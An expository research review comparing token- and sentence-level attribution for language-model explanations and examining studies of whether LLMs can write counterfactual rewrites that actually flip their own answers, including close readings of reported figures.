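Labeling accuracy measures an explanation's utility, not its faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses "utility" to mean whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal.

On infidelity, the automatic measure from the first study, sentences did much worse than tokens. For BERT on film reviews, Zafar and colleagues had to remove 15% of the text to change the label when they started with the top-ranked tokens, but 61% when they started with the top-ranked sentences. On Wikipedia the figures were 38% and 57%. In the first study, removing tokens from film reviews in random order changed the label after 58%, so by this measure the sentence ranking looks no better than chance.

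That seems too harsh on sentences, because the measure favors small units regardless of their value to a reader. Removing a sentence to get rid of one influential word also removes the words around it, which all count toward the total. Evidence in a review is also spread out. In one example from the paper, the top tokens came from all over a long complaint about a television series, so changing the label might require removing nearly every sentence.

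*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) found a similar split when it compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of short spans. Token scores were best at finding text whose removal changes the prediction, while span scores were best at finding text that preserves the prediction on its own. Span scores also helped a second model imitate the first most accurately. That second model stood in for people, so the result doesn't settle what helps human readers.

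### What a sentence score hides

A sentence score doesn't show which words in the sentence mattered. Suppose a classifier that predicts professions from biographies treats "she" as evidence that someone is a nurse. A token score could expose this, but if "She works at a children's hospital" gets a high sentence score, an auditor can't tell whether the model relied on "she" or "hospital". A sentence score can also hide opposing effects. "The acting is superb but the plot is a mess" may score close to zero even if both halves strongly influenced the model.

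*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini correctly advised against sending a customer who dislikes raw meat to a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scoring whole sentences identified the relevant ones but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. Splitting those sentences into phrases showed that it had, and raised the explanation's score on an automatic fidelity measure from 0.77 to 0.96. In a small study, four machine learning experts preferred explanations that scored hand-picked pieces of text to two automatic alternatives in 64% of comparisons.

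Other recent studies suggest that the best unit depends on the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked an AI judge to predict how a smaller language model would answer a second question about a passage. Telling the judge which sentence had most influenced the model's first answer raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while telling it the most influential word changed its accuracy by about a point at most. The judge could read the whole passage in every case, so the sentence gave it no new text. But *TokenShapley* (2025) reports that token-level scores were better at tracing details in an answer back to their source, with 82 to 85% accuracy against 70% for a sentence-level method. The two methods differed in more than unit size, and the test had only 197 examples.

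Scoring sentences is also more practical for large language models, because prompts can be long and each extra query costs money. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, score only sentences, arguing that a word is ambiguous without the statement it belongs to. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, score sentences first and then break the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. This keeps the number of queries manageable and recovers some of the detail that sentence scores lose, but it can miss an important word in a sentence with a low overall score, such as the mixed verdict on acting and plot.

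Amazon's Clarify also supports sentence-level scores. According to AWS's documentation page *ClarifyTextConfig*, the customer must choose whether each analysis computes SHAP values for tokens, sentences or paragraphs.

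## The Bochum study: language models that explain themselves by rewriting the input

SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain a model by running it many times or computing its gradients. Asking a large language model to explain itself takes less computation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested one form of self-explanation in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* They asked language models to rewrite a text so that the models' own answers would change, then checked whether they did.

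The rewritten text is meant to be a counterfactual explanation, a modified input that leads the model to a different output. If a model refuses a loan to someone earning $35,000 but would approve the same application with an income of $40,000, the second application is a counterfactual explanation of the refusal. It gives the applicant an income to aim for, which a list of importance scores does not. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested giving people this kind of information. Programs usually find counterfactuals by running the model on many changed inputs. In a self-generated counterfactual explanation, the model writes the changed input itself, without this search.

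### The three steps

In the test, the model answers a question, rewrites the question so that the answer would become a target chosen by the researchers, and then answers the rewritten question. The rewrite $x_{CE}$ is valid when the model's answer to it, $f(x_{CE})$, equals the target $y_{CE}$. The study's main measure, validity, is the percentage of rewrites that are valid.

In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters solved a problem about a care package. Ken puts jelly beans in a box until it weighs 2 pounds, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and doubles the total with gummy worms. The model correctly answered 16. The researchers then asked it for a version with the answer 25, and it changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to that version is 2 × (3 × 3 + 2) = 22. When the researchers gave the model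 this version as a new problem, it answered 26.

A starting weight of $w$ pounds gives a final weight of $2(3w + 2)$, so 3.5 pounds would have produced 25. The target was awkward because the last step doubles the weight, so the answer is even whenever both amounts of jelly beans are whole numbers.

The model's rewrite missed the target by 3, and its answer to the rewrite was wrong by 4. Validity depends only on the model's own answer, so the same rewrite would have counted as valid if the model had wrongly answered 25. A correct rewrite, with 3.5 pounds, would have counted as invalid if the model had miscalculated.

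### Models, datasets and prompts

The team tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Six came from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with one smaller and one larger model from each. The seventh was a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason at length before it answers.

The six datasets covered four kinds of task. The model had to judge sentiment in SST2, the film-review sentences from the 2021 tests, and in a set of financial tweets. In MGNLI, it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. DiscrimEval has 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, and in FolkTexts the model had to decide whether a person described in census data earns more than $50,000 a year. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

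For tasks with labels, the target was a randomly chosen label other than the model's first answer. For mathematics, it was the model's first answer plus a random whole number from 1 to 10. Because the targets were based on the model's answer rather than the correct one, a model could do well on the test even if its first answers were wrong.

The team used two kinds of prompt. In the unconstrained prompt, they asked the model for a rewrite. In the rationale-based prompt, they first asked it which parts of the text had caused its answer, then told it to alter only those parts. They ran everything at temperatures 0 and 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one.

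A good counterfactual changes as little as possible, since a small change shows more precisely what the answer depended on. The team therefore measured each valid rewrite's edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to produce it from the original, as a percentage of the longer text's length. Changing 2 pounds to 3 in the care-package problem alters one character out of about 440, a distance of 0.2%.

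### Film reviews and mathematics

Most models produced a rewrite nearly every time. The main exception was the smaller Gemma model, which produced one for 16% of the DiscrimEval scenarios, 19% of the mathematics problems and 0.2% of the FolkTexts descriptions. The table shows results, in percentages, for two contrasting tasks with the unconstrained prompt at temperature 0. In the last column, the earlier conversation was still in the model's context when it answered its rewrite.

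| Model (billions of parameters) | SST2: validity | SST2: edit distance | GSM8K: validity | GSM8K: validity with conversation in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 42 | 80 | 4 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 94 | 42 | 13 | 61 |
| Mistral (7) | 84 | 76 | 6 | 52 |
| Mistral Small (24) | 98 | 48 | 0 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 98 | 59 | 2 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 99 | 72 | 6 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32) | 92 | 49 | 3 | 54 |

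The film-review results are weaker than they look because the edit distances are large. Changing a single word in a short sentence already gives a fairly high percentage, but a distance of 72% means that little of the original is left, so the model has more or less written a new review. Its success shows that it can write a negative sentence and then recognize it as negative, but gives little evidence of why it called the original positive.

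The gap between the two tasks also overstates how much better the models predicted their own behavior on film reviews. SST2 has two labels, so a model that labeled its rewrites at random would score 50%, and the smaller Llama model scored below that. On GSM8K the model's answer has to match one exact number, which a random answer would almost never do.

The mathematics prompts also told the models to give only the final answer, so a failure could come from weak arithmetic or weak self-knowledge. A model might choose the right number to change and still fail because it can't solve the new problem without written working. Letting the models write out their working, and checking the true answer to each rewrite, would separate the two kinds of failure.

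Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though, because FolkTexts requires no calculation, and validity there was 6% for the smaller Llama model, 34% for the DeepSeek model and 67% for the larger Llama model. The larger Gemma model reached 100%, with an average edit distance of only 14%, so the task was possible.

### When the model can see the earlier conversation

When the conversation was included in the context, validity on GSM8K rose for all seven models, even though the rewrites were the same. Mistral Small's validity rose from 0% to 86%. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues concluded that supposedly irrelevant information was affecting the models' mathematical reasoning, and they took this as a sign that the reasoning was flawed.

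A simpler explanation is that the conversation contains the target number, so a model that has just read a request to make the answer 25 can reply "25" without solving anything. This probably accounts for most of the increase in mathematics, but it doesn't explain why validity sometimes fell. On DiscrimEval it fell for five of the seven models, and on SST2 it fell from 92% to 54% for the DeepSeek model, although the conversation contained the target label there too. It also contained the model's first answer, and some models may have stuck to that.

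In either case, the result without the conversation is the one that matters to users. Someone who follows the advice in a counterfactual explanation will submit a new application, and the model will evaluate it without the old one in its context.

### Two puzzles in the results

The preprint of February 2025 states that the smaller models tended to produce valid rewrites more often than the larger ones. Its own figures point the other way. With the unconstrained prompt at temperature 0, the larger model of each pair had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons, the smaller one in 5, and one was a tie. (One of the 12, Gemma on FolkTexts, means little, because the smaller model produced about one rewrite in total.)

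The sentence probably reverses "smaller" and "larger". It calls the pattern "somewhat expected" and gives the larger Gemma model's supposedly better score on MGNLI as an exception. The larger model actually scored 23% and the smaller one 91%, which would be an exception only if the pattern were that larger models do better.

The results for the rationale-based prompt on GSM8K are also puzzling. At temperature 0, the preprint reports a validity for Mistral Small of 74% without the conversation and 1% with it, the reverse of the usual pattern. At temperature 0.5, the same model has 1% and 67%, but the smaller Mistral model shows the reversal, with 45% and 3%. A real effect would be unlikely to move from one model to the other when the temperature changes, so someone may have swapped these pairs of numbers. Until that is settled, the 74% is poor evidence that asking for rationales helps with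 mathematics. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues published the study in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The published abstract keeps the main conclusion that models' predictions often disagree with their own counterfactual reasoning.

### How small could the change have been?

Even an edit distance of 50% could be the smallest change that works, and nobody can check every possible rewrite of a film review to find out. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using tasks with so few possible inputs that they could run a model on all of them. In one task, the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were only 1,920 combinations. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, used four features each.

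Knowing the model's answer to every input, the researchers could find the smallest change that would flip a given prediction. They measured distance by taking the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averaging over the features. The excess distance of a rewrite is then

$$ED = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

where $z$ is the original input, $z'$ is the model's rewrite and $z_M$ is the closest input that flips the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old, and the smallest change that flips the prediction is to raise the age to 34. A rewrite that raises it to 50 is valid but overshoots by 16 years. The ages span 79 years and there are two features, so the excess distance is 16/79 ÷ 2, or about 0.10.

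When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always flipped their own predictions but changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 reached 100% validity on all three tasks, with average excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This change is almost certain to flip the prediction, but it tells the user only that the model predicts higher prices for big houses.

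The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would flip the prediction. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, because the models now changed too little. The rewrites that worked were close to the smallest possible change, but no model found that exact change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

The Bochum study also tested three of the seven models, and two of them, the larger Llama model and the DeepSeek model, had much lower validity there on FolkTexts. The income task used by Mayne and colleagues is a simplified version of that dataset with only two features, and they told the models the allowed range of each. A model can therefore always pick an extreme value, so the high validity in their study may reflect an easier task rather than better self-knowledge.

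They also ruled out several alternative explanations for the failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91.4% of the failed rewrites still failed under every wording, so the failures weren't simply due to inconsistent answers. The reasoning models' failures weren't due to trouble measuring distance either, since o3 picked the closest of four candidates every time in a separate test. Weak arithmetic, which makes the GSM8K results harder to interpret, therefore can't explain o3's failures.

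The researchers found a better clue in the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model. In 30 samples, it never tried to predict its own answer, and it often referred to the model in question as if it were another system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggested that standard training does not encourage models to learn this skill, because it never rewards them for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

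### Larger models and better-looking edits

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give the clearest evidence that larger models more often succeed in rewriting an input so that their own answer changes. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the share of rewrites that flipped the model's answer, after allowing for differences in task, model family and prompt.

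The Bochum results fit this estimate only for the Llama models. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is about three doublings, which should add about 38 points, and average validity across the six datasets rose by 38 points between the two models. Between the two Mistral models it rose by only 3 points, although the estimate predicts 21. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters and their task demanded more precision. Larger models may be better at writing a text that clearly deserves the other label without being better at finding the point where their own answer changes.

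Kalyvas and colleagues also compared prompts. When they asked models to name their reasons before rewriting, much as the Bochum team's rationale-based prompt does, the models made smaller edits, and more of these edits fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. But the edits changed the model's answer less often. The prompt made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, so a user judging by eye would have preferred the less faithful explanations.

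All the models in these three studies came out in April 2025 or earlier, and current models are much more capable. If the size trend continues, current models should be more reliable at editing simple text so that their own answers change. It is less clear that they would find the smallest sufficient change, since o3 did not do so reliably even with two to four features.

### What a flipped answer shows

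These tests compare a model's outputs to measure whether what it writes about its behavior is consistent with how it behaves. A model can pass without revealing why it gave its first answer. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's neighborhood. When asked for a rewrite that it would approve, it raises the income from $35,000 to $350,000, and then approves the new application. The rewrite is valid but doesn't reveal that the neighborhood was the reason for the refusal. Kalyvas and colleagues accept this limit, describing such rewrites as useful evidence about a model's behavior but not as "direct access to its internal reasoning".

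Researchers who want evidence about the process itself have to measure something other than the model's own account. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar took this approach to a related problem in 2024, using signals from the model to detect hallucinations (fluent but false statements).

A model may not need self-knowledge to produce a valid rewrite. Any competent writer can turn a glowing review into a scathing one, and most classifiers will change their label. A useful control would be to have a different model write the rewrites. If those flipped the first model's answer just as often, a high validity score would not show any special ability to explain itself, just as a good infidelity score means less when an untrained classifier gets one too.

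A failed flip is more informative. A model that offers a rewrite is in effect predicting its own answer to it, and if it then answers differently, the prediction is false whatever happened inside the network. The failure doesn't reveal the cause, which could be poor self-knowledge, poor writing or, in mathematics, poor arithmetic. But people may still act on the false explanation. Mayne and colleagues imagine a clinician whose model rates a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, and states that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If the model would still predict high risk at 110, the clinician has learned something false about the model and may give the patient the wrong blood pressure target.
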